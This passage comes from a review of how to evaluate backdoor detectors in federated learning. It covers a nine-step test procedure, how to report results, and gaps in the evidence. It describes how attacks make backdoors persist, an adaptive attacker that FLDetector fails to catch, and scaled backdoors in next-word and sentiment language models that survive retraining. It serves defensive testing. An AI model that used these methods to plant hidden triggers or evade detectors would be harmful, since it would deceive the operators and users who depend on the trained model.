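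Training settings also affect persistence. Dao and colleagues found that a larger server step size made the model learn a fixed-trigger backdoor faster during the attack and forget it faster afterwards. If two detectors are tested with different step sizes, a difference in persistence may be due to the step size rather than the detectors. Persistence also depends on the attackers' data. Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two attacks designed to make backdoors last, did better when all malicious clients used the same dataset.

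### A test procedure

The following tests combine these lessons. Ideally, an operator would run them on the real model, with the data divided among clients as it will be in use.

1. **Train without attackers**, once with plain averaging and once with the detector. The difference in accuracy is the cost of the detector, and every flag is a false positive. In 300 rounds with ten clients each, the server receives 3,000 honest updates. If the detector flags none of them, its false positive rate is probably below 0.1%, although repeated updates from the same clients make this estimate less certain. Apply every trigger to the clean model as well, and record how often it works.

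2. **Attack plain averaging.** An attack that fails without a defence cannot test one. On FEMNIST, the split trigger worked on only 0.2% of inputs under plain averaging, so its 0.1% success under Krum is no evidence that Krum helped.

3. **Repeat the attack with a perfect filter** that removes every malicious update. The experimenter knows which clients are malicious, so this is easy to do. The result shows how much of the attack's success a detector could prevent.

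4. **Choose clients at random.** Many tests force a fixed number of attackers into every round. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, calculate what this assumes in a system with 100 clients and ten per round. To have a 99% chance of at least four attackers in a round, 71 of the 100 clients would have to be malicious. They recommend testing with 1% to 10% malicious clients. The smaller share requires longer tests, because 300 rounds then contain only about 30 malicious updates. Even if the detector catches all 30, its true recall could be as low as 90%.

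5. **Vary the heterogeneity.** Use identically distributed data, at least two levels of skew, such as α = 0.5 and α = 0.1, and a natural division by user if one exists. *Decoding FL Defenses* tested the trimmed mean on pictures of clothing at these two levels. Accuracy without an attack was almost the same, at 88% and 86%. Under attack it was 80% at the milder level and 59% at the more severe one.

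6. **Match the attackers' budgets.** When comparing two attacks, keep the number of malicious clients, the number of updates they send and the number of poisoned examples the same. For a split trigger, include the same attackers with the full trigger, test each piece alone and try more than one layout.

7. **Include an attacker who knows the detector.** *Decoding FL Defenses* designed one for FLDetector that stayed as close to the predicted updates as honest clients do. With 20% malicious clients and federated averaging, FLDetector missed all of them on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, it missed two thirds and flagged 17% of honest clients. The attacker should also know the threshold, and in one version of the test should see every honest update, as in the tests by Fenaux and colleagues.

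8. **Stop the attack and keep training** for at least 100 rounds with honest clients only. Include both a repeated attack and a single scaled one, since Krum's results differed so much between them.

9. **Repeat everything with several random seeds** and report each result. If a backdoor succeeds completely in three runs and fails in two, the average of 60% describes none of them.

Realistic conditions can weaken attacks considerably. Chen and colleagues ran six backdoor attacks on image, text and tabular data without a defence. Several worked almost perfectly under ideal conditions but became unstable when clients took part at random and differed in data, computing power and connection quality. Adding attackers did not always make the attacks stronger. Some attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, so random participation alone is not a defence.

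Chen and colleagues also underestimate how often attackers can attack in consecutive rounds. They put the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at 0.001%, but this is the chance for one particular client. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, at least one takes part in 67% of rounds, and the chance of this happening in five consecutive rounds is about 13%.

### Reporting the results together

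Precision, recall, accuracy and attack success can each look good while the system as a whole fails. For example, attack success can be low because the model has learned too little to be useful. In tests by Dao and colleagues on FEMNIST, a defence called robust learning rate, which reverses the direction of some parameter changes, held four of five backdoor attacks to 0.3% success or less. But the model's accuracy without an attack was only 28%, compared with 75% for plain averaging.

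Overall accuracy can hide damage too. *Decoding FL Defenses* trained a model on a version of CIFAR-10 in which one class had ten times as many images as each of the others. Under an attack meant to ruin the model, overall accuracy was 48%, but the average of the per-class accuracies was 27% because the model did much better on the largest class. Measuring accuracy for each class, and for clients with rare data, would also show whether the detector is excluding useful honest updates.

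Reading the measures together can help locate a failure. If recall and attack success are both high, the trigger may already work on the clean model, or a few missed updates may plant the backdoor. If both are low, the attack may be weak, or clipping, rather than the detector, may be stopping it. The tests without attackers, with plain averaging, and with a perfect filter help distinguish these cases.

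An average over time can also hide rounds in which the attack succeeds. Under the robust learning rate defense, a rare-input trigger on CIFAR-10 had an average success rate of 2.8% over the last 30 rounds of the attack, but the rate had reached 100% at some point in the run. An evaluation should therefore report the highest success rate and how much the rate varies over time, as well as the average. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the average and variation of both attack success and accuracy over the last tenth of training.

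### Gaps in the evidence

Most of these results come from small image models. Dao and colleagues used models with fewer than 20 million parameters and gave each client at most 500 training examples. They also tested two language tasks, predicting the next word in Reddit comments and the sentiment of tweets. A scaled attack kept its success rate above 95% on both tasks through 200 further rounds of honest training. The attackers poisoned all of their examples and faced no detectors, so these tests show that such models are vulnerable but not how well a detector would protect them.

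Lian and colleagues compared split and full triggers only as patches on images, with five seeds per setting. They added the tests with separated pieces after seeing the main results and describe these tests as exploratory. Moving the pieces to the corners changed both the distance between them and their position in the image, so it's unclear which change made splitting more effective.

Evidence from real systems is even scarcer. Chen and colleagues examined 14 federated learning platforms and simulators, including ones from Google, Microsoft and Huawei, and found that only three offered a defence against poisoning, such as Krum. So few operators can have measured how often a detector raises false alarms over months of ordinary training, when phones drop out, software changes and new users join.
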